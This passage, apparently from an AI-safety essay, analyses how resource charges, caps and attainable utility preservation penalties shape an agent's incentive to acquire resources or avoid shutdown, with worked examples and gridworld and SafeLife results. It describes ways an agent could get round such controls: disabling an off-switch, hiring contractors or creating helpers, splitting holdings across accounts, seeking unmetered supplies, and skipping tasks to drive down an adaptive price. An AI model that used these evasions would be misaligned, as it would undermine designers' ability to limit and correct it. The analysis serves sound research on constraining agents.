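A separate objection is that the theorems concern options and, through terminal states, shutdown, rather than resources. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for their conjecture about resource accumulation. An agent might keep its options open without taking as many resources as it can. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

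Gallow's results partly agree with the theorems. An agent with random desires is biased towards choices that allow more choices later, but this bias need not favour survival or wealth. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that picks a plan according to random desires and sticks to it is likely to play, which gives it more options but a greater risk of death.

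Gallow adds that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. The same caution applies to the table above, because the probability of 0.97 comes from a choice between one free option and 99 charged ones. With 1,000 free options instead of one, the resource would be the best choice only 9 per cent of the time, even without a charge.

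Turner and colleagues could reply that money, energy and computing power typically widen an agent's options, so a result about options covers many cases of acquisition. That is plausible, and the calculations with n charged options link acquisition to options in the same way. But the link has to be shown for each resource. A second key to the same door, for example, gives the agent one more key but no new option.

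A penalty on resources also can't remove the value of options that require no resources. The Pac-Man count assumed that survival needed a resource, but in the game itself the player survives by moving away from the ghost, which uses up nothing that a designer would be likely to penalize. A resource penalty of any size would then leave the count at four permutations out of six. An agent that can avoid shutdown without acquiring anything still has the same reason to do so, and a designer who wants to remove that reason has to change how the reward treats shutdown.

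## Resources that lower later charges or escape them

Some acquisitions, unlike those considered so far, reduce the charges on the agent's later work. An efficient machine reduces the number of units that future jobs require, and a supply that the charge doesn't count lets the agent work without being charged. A linear charge can make an agent want such things even if it had no use for them before the charge was added.

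### A tool that saves more units than it takes

Suppose an agent has N jobs to do, and each uses 10 units of energy. Energy is a metered resource, which means that the reward includes a charge of λ for each unit used. The agent can first make a tool, which takes 40 units and reduces the energy for each job to 5 units. The tool doesn't make the jobs quicker or better, so if energy is plentiful and there is no charge, the agent gains nothing by making it.

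If the agent will do all the jobs anyway, the charge is 10Nλ without the tool and (40 + 5N)λ with it. The tool is therefore worth

10Nλ − (40 + 5N)λ = (5N − 40)λ

which is positive whenever N is more than 8. The price doesn't affect this condition, because the agent pays for the tool and saves on the jobs at the same λ. With 100 jobs the tool is worth 460λ, which is 460 points at a price of 1 and 2,300 at a price of 5. A designer who raised the price to discourage the agent from making the tool would make the tool more attractive.

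This matters most when making the tool has a downside that the charge doesn't include. Suppose making it also takes time, which lowers the agent's task reward by 230 points. With 100 jobs, the agent makes the tool only if 460λ is more than 230, so it makes the tool at λ = 0.6 but not at λ = 0.4.

Discounting changes how many jobs it takes to justify the tool, but λ still cancels. If the agent does one job per step forever, starting one step after it makes the tool, the discounted savings total 5λγ/(1 − γ). This exceeds 40λ for any positive λ when γ is above 8/9.

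Unlike the problem with the solar panels under a net charge, this result doesn't depend on credits, because the agent is charged for every unit it uses and gets nothing back. The tool resembles a cheap lunch in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, but it returns savings instead of energy. An agent that ranked its task strictly above the charge would also make the tool whenever N was above 8.

This result may suit a designer who wants to save energy, since the tool cuts consumption over 100 jobs from 1,000 units to 540, as a good energy tax should. But if the designer wanted to limit what the agent can do, the charge has backfired, because the agent now has equipment that lets it do nearly twice as much with the same supply.

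### When the agent can drop the jobs

Now suppose each of the 100 jobs is worth 100 points and the agent can refuse them. Without the tool, each job costs 10λ, so the agent stops working when λ reaches 10. With the tool, the 100 jobs together earn 10,000 points and cost 540λ, so they remain worth doing until λ reaches about 18.5.

| Price λ | Best total without the tool | Best total with the tool available | Value of the tool | Energy used with the tool available |
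|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 9,460 | 460 | 540 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 7,300 | 2,300 | 540 |
| 10 | 0 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 540 |
| 15 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 540 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool's value rises to 4,600 points at a price of 10, then falls to zero at about 18.5. Up to 10, the tool reduces the charges on jobs the agent would do anyway. Above 10, the agent would do no jobs without the tool, so the tool's value is what the jobs earn minus the full charge, and that amount falls as the price rises.

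A high enough λ therefore stops the agent from making the tool. The choke price formula from earlier gives the same answer, since 10,000 points divided by 540 units is about 18.5 points per unit. But a designer who didn't know about the tool would calculate a choke price of 10, and might set λ at 12 to be safe. If the agent then worked out how to make the tool, its energy use would go from zero to 540 units.

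The margin of safety this requires depends on the number of jobs. With N jobs, the agent makes the tool at prices up to 100N/(40 + 5N), if N is above 8. This maximum is 11.1 for ten jobs and 19.8 for a thousand, and it approaches 20 as N grows. If the tool cut energy use to 1 unit per job, the maximum would approach 100 instead.

### Units the charge doesn't count

An unmetered resource is one the charge doesn't cover. If an unmetered unit can fully replace a metered one that the agent would otherwise have acquired, it is worth λ, the per-unit charge the agent avoids.

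In the running example, an agent that faces a price of 10 per unit and finds one unmetered unit buys 2.2 units instead of 3.2. Its chance of success stays the same, and it saves 10 points. At a price of 1, it would have saved 1 point. Once the agent has stopped buying, another unmetered unit is worth only what it adds to the task. A fifth unit, for example, adds 5.3 points.

The agent will also expend effort to avoid the charge. Suppose it can get any number of unmetered units, but the effort for each lowers its reward by 4 points. At a charge of 3 points per unit, it prefers metered units and takes 5.6 of them. If the designer raises the charge to 10, the agent switches to the unmetered supply and takes 5.1 units, rather than the 3.2 it would take if all units were metered. Raising the charge further has no effect on this agent, because it never gives up more than 4 points for a unit. The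 designer may still think the charge has worked, because the agent no longer takes metered units.

The agent can also escape the charge by having someone else do the work. Suppose a contractor will do the 100 jobs for a total fee of 200 points but uses 12 units of energy per job. If the charge counts only the agent's own energy, the agent compares 200 points with 540λ, the charge for doing the jobs itself with the tool. It hires the contractor whenever λ is above 0.37, and total energy use rises from 540 units to 1,200.

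Counting the energy that contractors use on the agent's behalf would fix this example, since 1,200 metered units would be worse for the agent than 540. Applying this fix in general is much harder, because the designer has to decide which of other people's many actions to attribute to the agent.

### What a lower price is worth

An agent under a charge also benefits if the price falls. Write V(λ) for the best expected total it can get at price λ, and k* for the amount it buys. If the price falls by a small amount, the agent gains that amount on each unit it was already buying. It may also buy a little more, but near the best quantity a small change in purchases makes almost no difference to the total. The rate at which the total changes with the price is therefore

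dV/dλ = −k*

This is a case of the envelope theorem. *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, an online tutorial, uses the theorem to derive the same rule for a firm, known as Hotelling's lemma. When the price of an input rises, the firm's maximum profit falls at a rate equal to the quantity of that input it uses.

In the running example, cutting the price from 10 to 9 raises the agent's expected total from 47.8 to 51.1, a gain of 3.3 points. The gain must lie between 3.2, which the agent would get without changing its behavior, and 3.4, the number of units it buys at the new price. An agent with 100 jobs to do and no tool gains far more from a one-point cut if the original price is below 10, because it buys 1,000 units. The tool reduces that gain to 540 points, so efficient equipment gives an agent less reason to seek a lower price.

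In the running example, abolishing the charge would be worth 9.8 points to the agent at a price of 1, 52.2 at a price of 10, and 100 at any price of 50 or more. An unlimited unmetered supply is worth the same, because either way the agent gets everything free. A designer who sets the price above the choke price therefore gives the agent the most to gain from escaping the charge entirely, even though the agent buys nothing at that price and a small price cut is worth nothing to it.

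An agent that would gain from a lower resource charge has an incentive to lower it only if some action that would do so is worth taking. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a similar argument about people's power to override an AI system. For an agent that is certain of its goal, a standing chance of being overridden lowers the expected achievement of almost any goal, so a smaller chance is better. Clark says the value of a smaller chance is merely "a regret" unless some action to reduce the chance is worth taking, in which case it becomes an incentive.

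The incentive also depends on how the designer writes the reward. A future price cut helps the agent if its total uses whatever price is in force at the time, but changing a recorded price does nothing for it if the price is a constant in the reward by which it judges every plan. Similarly, an agent gains from a meter error if its reward depends on the meter reading, but not if its reward depends on the actual number of units. A reward based on the actual number is much harder to build, because somebody still has to measure the units.

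Clark makes an exception for agents that are uncertain about their objective and expect human correction to improve it. A similar exception could apply to a charge. An agent that took λ as evidence of harm to other people, and cared about that harm, would not want λ lowered unless the harm also decreased.

### Charging for ability

One could reply that the designer should charge for gains in ability instead of units of energy. Energy is easy to count, but the worry was about what the agent can do with it. A charge on gains in ability could also apply to the tool and the unmetered supply.

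The best-known proposal of this kind is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They were concerned with side effects, such as a factory robot breaking equipment that its reward doesn't cover. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described AUP's penalty as a measure of how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

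The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could get if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for goal i. The agent also has an action ∅, which does nothing. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

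where R is the task reward and scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability if it does nothing. Dividing by the scale means that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference. The value of λ still has to suit the size of the task reward, so AUP solves only part of the scaling problem.

In the tool example, suppose the agent has 1,000 units of energy and there is one auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point for each job of some other kind. These jobs also take 10 units each, or 5 with the tool. Suppose too that there is no discounting and that the agent must make the tool now or never. Without the tool, the agent could do 100 of these jobs. Making it would leave 960 units, enough for 192. The penalty is 92, the scale is 100 and the deduction is 0.92λ. AUP therefore penalizes making the tool, whereas the charge on energy rewarded it with a saving of 460λ.

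But the penalty is zero if the agent can make the tool at any time. An agent that does nothing now could still make the tool a step later and do 192 of the other jobs, so doing nothing has the same value as making the tool. AUP penalizes changes in what the agent could do, and making a tool that is always available doesn't change that.

With discounting, AUP does penalize the agent for bringing the auxiliary goal closer. Suppose the agent can't start on that goal without the tool, and γ is 0.996. Each step of progress towards the tool then adds a penalty of about 0.004λ, because it brings the goal one step closer. Ignoring the discount on the penalties, the total is about 0.4λ for a tool that takes 100 steps to build and 0.004λ for one that takes a single step. So AUP discourages slow acquisition much more than quick acquisition, which may not be what a designer wants.

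AUP treats an unmetered generator the same as a metered one, since both raise the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Lowering λ doesn't affect the AUP penalty, because the auxiliary goals include no charge and the agent can pursue them equally well at any λ.

### The gridworld experiments

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, describes the first experiments in full. The agents had up to 20 steps in each of five tiny grid worlds, and each world contained one tempting mistake. In four of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. The mistake was pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone, depending on the world. In the fifth, the agent earned 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the mistake was putting the vase back afterwards.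 The researchers subtracted 2 points from the performance score for each mistake, but the agents never saw this deduction.

The default settings were 30 random auxiliary rewards, a λ of 0.67 and a γ of 0.996. One AUP agent learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. The other AUP agents used that agent's estimates of the auxiliary values but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Three of these planning agents each changed one design feature. The comparison also included an ordinary learner and an earlier method, relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

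| Agent | Worlds where it fell short of the best outcome |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | Off-switch |
| AUP, planning ahead | None |
| Planning AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Planning AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| Planning AUP, penalizing only losses of ability | Off-switch |
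| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |

Of the five, the off-switch is the most closely related to power. The episode would end unless the agent disabled the switch within two steps. The agent could do nothing on the first step and still disable the switch on the second, so comparing one step of action with one step of inaction showed almost no difference. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point per step while the agent is on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1 in the thesis's calculation, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Planning several steps of inaction ahead, called a rollout, corrects this. A rollout would also register the effect of accepting a tool if the offer expired within those steps, but not if the offer stayed open.

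The switch also shows why AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that would otherwise shut down gains ability by preventing the shutdown, so penalizing only losses doesn't discourage the agent from preventing it.

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good results, but the value of λ mattered more. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished by reaching the goal. Finishing ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent was left with 1 − λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

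None of the five worlds contained a resource the agent could accumulate, so the results are weak evidence about acquisition. They are good evidence that the choice of comparison matters.

### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for making grey cells in certain places, or for removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which had no effect on its reward.

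Each agent trained for about 5 million steps on sets of eight random environments, and the researchers evaluated it on those same environments. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a small neural network trained to compress views of the game into one number. The researchers gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without any penalty.

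| Task | AUP's reward compared with plain PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of plain PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Make grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The 28 per cent figure is probably a little too favourable. In a separate set of runs on the same easy task, the default settings produced 98 per cent of plain PPO's reward and just over half of its side effects.

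A cruder penalty, on the number of cells that differed from the start, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks. This is unsurprising, because in a static world the penalty measures nearly the same thing as the side-effect score. In the fourth task, where the world keeps changing on its own, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, which favours measuring ability over counting things. But a high λ again stopped useful work. As Turner and colleagues raised its final value beyond 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving.

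These agents were small by 2026 standards and were trained from scratch on games, so the percentages are not forecasts for a system that can plan a supply chain.

### Compared with what?

AUP needs a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. If the baseline is the starting state, AUP penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but creates the problem with the vase. The rescued vase would have broken without the agent, so AUP penalizes the agent for as long as the vase is intact, and the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

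AUP therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that step, called the stepwise inaction baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that this baseline avoided three bad incentives when combined with a suitable measure of change, though the paper doesn't claim a complete solution.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where comparing outcomes with doing nothing from the current state goes wrong. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a rollout, the agent is charged for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door and leaves it open. The agent would have a reason to close the door if the comparison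 were with a world in which it had never acted.

Krakovna and colleagues' own method rewards the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. In its simplest form, this can directly reward acquisition. The agent has a reason to take food from a person who is about to eat it, because somebody might later want a task done with the food. They fix this by giving the agent full credit once it is as able to complete those tasks as it would have been by default, and they prove that the fix works in deterministic environments. The agent then gets no extra credit for extra resources, but no penalty either.

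*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that undoing an effect can be good or bad, and that existing baselines allow either both kinds of undoing or neither. An agent should close a door that it opened only as a means to its task, but it shouldn't put a vase back on a conveyor belt when the point was to save the vase. The paper adds that doing nothing isn't always safe, because an agent driving a car on a motorway would crash.

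Their objection about sensitive environments bears more directly on the size of the penalty. If every ordinary action has large and unpredictable consequences, every action incurs a large penalty. The agent then does nothing unless λ is very small, and a very small λ may not prevent serious harm. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses looking a fixed number of steps ahead as a compromise, but the comparison then omits effects that arrive after the last step. The review suggests that some short-term undoing may be acceptable or even useful.

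Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, say that the original AUP had no principled way to choose λ. They propose adjusting it according to the harm observed during use. Under their conditions, the long-run rate of harm stays within a target the designer sets. This improves on guessing, but someone must be able to recognize the harm.

### Helpers and other people

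The Q values in AUP describe what the agent itself could achieve. If it creates a helper, a separate agent that acts on its behalf, the helper may do a great deal without adding to the first agent's ability. The stepwise baseline makes this worse because it never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. Once the helper exists, the first agent can stay idle while the helper works, and only the steps taken to create the helper count toward the penalty.

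The usual reply is to use rollouts, which compare what happens after the helper exists with what would have happened without it. *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that rollouts help only partly. Once the helper exists, the comparison works much like one with a world in which the first agent never acted. That can discourage the helper from achieving the auxiliary goals, but doesn't prevent it from becoming able to achieve them. This matters to a designer worried about accumulated resources, since a helper could hold a large stock and leave it unused.

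Another repair uses the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, on the grounds that an agent mostly gathers power to get better at its task. The agent then has less to gain from equipment that improves its prospects, whether it or something else operates the equipment. But a penalty on ability at the agent's own task no longer protects unrelated things like vases, and it still disappears whenever the agent does nothing. More generally, the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, which the agent partly controls. An agent that limits its own future choices can look less able than one would expect from the equipment around it.

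AUP also does not directly account for anyone else's ability. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes this point and discusses alternatives that reward an agent for preserving the abilities of other agents or of people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and instead prioritizes a limit on harm to others over the agent's objective.

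These approaches need a measure of power, which is harder to get than a count of kilowatt-hours. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure that doesn't depend on a distribution of reward functions, because a person has one set of preferences, not a random one. AUP with random auxiliary goals doesn't meet that requirement. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its environment, from text records of what the agent did. Turner's thesis rejected empowerment as a penalty because its value can jump when the designer changes the time horizon.

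Rewarding an agent for other people's power doesn't necessarily limit its own. In an example from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot opens boxes of switches that each control part of the world. If every box holds ten switches and a person can use only four of them, the robot hands over those four and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time and add nothing to the person's power. After ten boxes, the person has 40 switches and the robot has 60.

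## Steep charges, fixed fees and caps

Ability is hard to measure, so a designer may prefer to keep counting units and change how the charge grows with their number. Write C(k) for the charge on k units and G(k), as before, for the expected task reward of an agent that buys k units. The agent buys nothing exactly when

C(k) ≥ G(k) − G(0) for every k above zero

With C(k) = λk, this condition is the choke price rule. The calculations below apply the same condition to other charges, starting with the running example, in which a task is worth 100 points and k units give a success probability of 1 − exp(−0.5k).

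### Charges that start gently and climb

A quadratic charge deducts (λ/2)k² from the reward. The marginal charge is λk, which is zero when the agent holds nothing and rises with each unit it acquires. The agent therefore acquires resources until the marginal gain, 50 × exp(−0.5k), equals λk.

At λ = 10 the agent buys 1.9 units, compared with 3.2 under a linear charge of 10. At λ = 50 it still buys 0.7 units, though a linear charge of 50 would stop it from buying any. At λ = 1,000 it buys 0.05. The purchase never reaches zero, because the first very small amount of the resource adds reward at 50 points per unit and incurs almost no charge.

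This depends on the agent being able to acquire arbitrarily small amounts of the resource. If the resource comes in whole units, the first unit adds 39.3 points and incurs a charge of λ/2, so the agent acquires nothing once λ reaches 78.7. In the task where the agent needs five units for a 90 per cent chance of earning 100 points, the charge on five units is 12.5λ, and the agent acquires nothing once λ reaches 7.2.

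### Fixed fees and bulk discounts

A fixed fee is a deduction for buying any amount. If the designer adds a fee to a linear charge of 1 per unit, the agent in the running example still buys 7.8 units, because the fee doesn't change the charge for each additional unit. The agent stops buying only when the fee exceeds 90.2 points, its expected total without the fee.

A fixed fee on every order also encourages stockpiling. Suppose an agent burns one unit of fuel per step. It loses 50 points for each order and 0.01 points per step for each unit in store. If it orders Q units at a time, it loses an average of 50/Q points per step in fees and 0.01 × Q/2 in holding charges. The total is smallest when Q is 100. Without the fee, the agent would order fuel as it needed it and store almost none.

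A charge with falling marginal cost works like a bulk discount. Under a charge of 10√k, the first unit costs 10 points but the hundredth costs only 0.5. The agent in the running example buys 6.5 units, about twice as many as under a linear charge of 10. If the designer raises the multiplier from 10, the purchase shrinks to 2.5 units at a multiplier of 45 and then drops straight to zero, so such a charge can rule out small purchases but can't limit an agent to them.

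### Goals that keep growing

If a task has limited value, any charge that grows without limit will bound how much the agent buys. This doesn't hold for the paperclip maker, which earns 3 points from every unit of steel. A linear charge either stops it from buying or doesn't restrain it at all. A quadratic charge limits it to 3/λ units, which is 3,000 at λ = 0.001 and three at λ = 1. Under the square-root charge, it takes all the steel whenever more than about 11 units are available. Multiplying that charge by a hundred raises the threshold to about 111,000 units, which would not deter an agent with a planet's worth of steel.

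Returns can also increase. Suppose every pair of components the agent owns is worth 1 point, so k components earn k(k − 1)/2. A linear charge of 10 per component deters the agent only if at most 21 components are available. With a larger supply it takes them all, and a higher charge only raises the number it needs for a net gain. A quadratic charge behaves here as a linear one does with steel: the agent takes nothing if λ is at least 1, and takes everything if λ is below 1 and the supply is large enough. A cubic charge would limit how many components the agent takes, but no fixed power of k would do so if each component doubled the agent's reward.

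A charge bounds acquisition from an unlimited supply only if it eventually outgrows the returns. The designer therefore has to know how fast the returns grow, including growth from technology the agent hasn't invented yet. A hard limit on the number of units doesn't require this knowledge.

### Splitting the stock

Steep charges have a weakness that linear ones lack. If an agent divides k units equally among n accounts, and the designer charges each account separately, the total quadratic charge is

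n × (λ/2)(k/n)² = (λ/2)k²/n

At λ = 10, the charge on ten units is 500 points if they are held in one account, 50 if they are split evenly across ten accounts, and 5 if they are split evenly across a hundred. The agent in the running example acquires 1.9 units with one account, 4.7 with ten and 8.2 with a hundred. The accounts could be helpers, subsidiaries, or days, if the count resets daily.

Under a linear charge, the total is the same however the agent divides the units. Any charge with this property must satisfy C(a + b) = C(a) + C(b) for all quantities a and b, and the only such charges that never go negative are linear. This is a serious advantage of the linear charge, because the designer of a steep charge must decide which holdings belong to the same agent, and the contractor case showed how hard that is.

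Fees and bulk discounts create the opposite incentive. Under the charge of 10√k, ten agents that each hold four units lose 200 points in total, but one agent holding all forty loses only about 63. If the ten share a goal, they do better by putting all the units under one agent's control, which may be what the designer was trying to prevent.

### Thresholds and caps

A designer who doesn't mind the agent acquiring a few units might penalize only those beyond the first four, subtracting μ points for each. At four units, acquiring slightly more adds reward at a rate of 50 × exp(−2), or about 6.8 points per unit, before the penalty. If μ is 5, the agent acquires 4.6 units. If μ is 6.8 or more, it stops at exactly four, as it would under a hard cap.

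If the charge rises gently from the threshold, the agent's purchases only approach the cap as the charge is made steeper. With a deduction of (μ/2)(k − 4)² beyond four units, the agent buys 4.5 units at μ = 10 and 4.07 at μ = 100.

The 6.8 points are the cap's shadow price, the rate at which the agent's best expected total would rise if the designer relaxed the limit. The cap prevents further purchases but doesn't remove their value, so an agent that found a fifth unit outside the cap would accept up to 5.3 points of effort to get it. If the task were worth 10,000 points, the shadow price would be 677 points. The cap would still limit the agent to four units, but a threshold charge of 10 points per unit would let it buy 12.4.

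| Charge on k units | Units bought in the running example | Units of steel bought at 3 points each | Effect of splitting among n accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10k | 3.2 | None | None |
| 5k² | 1.9 | 0.3 | Divides the charge by n |
| 10√k | 6.5 | All, if more than 11 are available | Multiplies the charge by √n |
| 50 + k | 7.8 | All, if more than 25 are available | Adds 50 for each extra account |
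| 10 per unit beyond four | 4 | 4 | Adds four free units for each extra account |
| Cap of four | 4 | 4 | Allows four more units for each extra account |

A linear price of 6.8 also leads the agent in the running example to buy four units, but the agent would gain more from abolishing the price than from abolishing the cap. Without the price, its expected total would rise by 40.6 points, from 59.4 to 100. Without the cap, it would rise by only 13.5, from 86.5 to 100. A designer worried about agents that try to escape the rules therefore has some reason to prefer the cap.

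A cap, however, gives the agent no reason to economize within its allowance. The machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips would use every test the cap allowed, even if the last one added very little, while a penalty of 0.1 stopped it after three. Combining a small penalty with a cap would handle both problems.

A cap can also give an agent a reason to acquire equipment that saves energy. For example, the 100 jobs worth 100 points each use 10 units of energy apiece, or 5 once the agent has used 40 units to get a tool. With a cap of 540 units, the agent can do 54 jobs without the tool and all 100 with it, so the tool is worth 4,600 points. With a cap of 1,000 units or more, the tool is worth nothing, whereas even a small charge per unit would have made it worth having.

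### When a price can replace a cap

The standard model for comparing the two is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a limit on the expected total or long-run average of a second quantity, such as resource use. The main reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, which Routledge describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while maximizing throughput.

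The usual approach turns the limit into a price. For any λ of zero or more, find the plan that maximizes

expected task reward − λ × (expected use − cap)

The term λ × cap is the same for every plan, so this agent chooses as it would under a linear charge of λ. Its best value is an upper bound on the value of any plan that respects the cap, because the deduction for such a plan is zero or negative. The λ that minimizes this bound is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the running example with a cap of four units, the multiplier is 6.8 and the bound is 86.5 points, exactly what the capped agent earns.

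A duality gap is any difference between the lowest bound and the best value under the cap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, found no gap in a broad class of problems about expected totals. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends the result to a general class of policies and concludes that caps and hand-picked prices produce the same set of best trade-offs.

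Every cap has an equivalent price when returns diminish steadily, as in the running example, because each price then has a single best quantity. This fails for the task that needs five units. Suppose the cap is 2.5 units of expected use. The best plan under the cap is to toss a coin and buy five units on heads, which earns 45 points on average. With a price instead of a cap, the agent buys all five units at any price below 18 and none at any price above it. At a price of exactly 18, the bound is also 45, so there is no duality gap. But buying five units, buying none and tossing the coin are then equally good, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin toss.

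Suppose steel is worth 3 points per unit and an agent may acquire at most 1,000 units. The Lagrange multiplier on the cap is then 3. The capped agent does not need to randomize, because it can acquire exactly 1,000 units. If a charge of 3 points per unit replaces the cap, the agent is indifferent between acquiring 1,000 units, none, or the entire supply.

### The scalarization fallacy

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explained this problem in the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). He calls it the scalarization fallacy, the belief that once we know the right multipliers, we can merge all the rewards into one and solve an ordinary decision problem. An ordinary problem always has an optimal policy that never randomizes. Some constrained problems can be solved only by randomizing, so a solution to the merged problem may be wrong for the original one.

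His example has a left state and a right state. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of task reward but scores −1 on a second measure. In the right state it can only stay, which adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts, and the expected score on the second measure must not be negative. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. Always moving from the left state breaks the limit, and always staying there earns 0.25 points on average. Staying there with probability 2/3 just satisfies the limit and earns 0.5. If we instead multiply the second measure by a fixed number and add it to the task reward, the agent always moves when the multiplier is below 1, always stays when it is above 1, and is indifferent when it is exactly 1.

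The best probability also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. If it starts there 60 per cent of the time, it should stay with probability 1/3. An agent with a cap on expected use therefore can't decide what to do in one situation without knowing how likely the others are, whereas an agent facing a linear charge can.

Szepesvári argues that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints on expected values. The hypothesis, from Richard Sutton, is that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal captures all goals and purposes. Szepesvári's essay shows that telling an agent to use at most a certain amount of a resource on average can differ from charging it any fixed penalty per unit. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues later tried to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

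An agent with few caps needs little randomness. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove under mild conditions that a problem with J limits on expected totals has a solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies. With one cap, the agent therefore needs at most two policies and a biased coin to choose between them. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly proves that an agent with K limits never has to randomize in more than K states. Even this little randomness may be unwelcome, because random choices are hard to explain and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them, as Szepesvári notes.

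The match between caps and prices also assumes that the designer knows how the world responds to the agent's actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only the range in which a transition probability lies and judges each policy by its worst case. The best policy again jumps between two extremes at a critical multiplier, but now there is a duality gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

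### Prices that adjust

A designer could search for the right price instead of calculating it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes raising the penalty slowly, while the agent quickly finds its best policy at each level, until the agent satisfies the limit. This would work in the running example. In the five-unit task, however, it would push the price past 18, and the agent would go from buying five units to buying none, without stopping at an average of 2.5.

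Szepesvári argues that changing the price slowly can't work when the solution has to be random, because the policy keeps swinging between extremes. He proposes changing the price quickly and the policy slowly, and shows this working in a simulation with one state and two actions, though he says he has not seen a complete analysis. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) saw similar swings when training a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, although averages over several runs looked stable. Fixed multipliers came close to the right behaviour when the limit was near the highest or lowest possible value.

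Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make use of the swings. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. No fixed weights on the two regions make the right behaviour the only optimal one. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent never leaves that region, and if both are 1, every policy is equally good. So they keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates, raising a region's weight when the agent has spent too little time there and lowering it when the agent has spent more than enough. The agent then switches between policies that would each be wrong on their own, but its behaviour averaged over time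 is right.

The same method would work for the five-unit task if the agent faced it repeatedly. Suppose the price starts at 17.5, and after each task the designer raises it by 0.4 points for every unit bought above 2.5 or lowers it by 0.4 points for every unit below. The agent buys five units, and the price rises to 18.5. It then buys none, and the price falls back to 17.5. This cycle repeats, so the agent uses an average of 2.5 units per task.

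This agent treats each price as given. An agent that planned ahead could skip 17 tasks to lower the price to 0.5, then buy on every second task at that price. Its long-run average would still be 2.5 units, so the cap would still hold, but the charge would almost disappear.

### Average use and the use in every run

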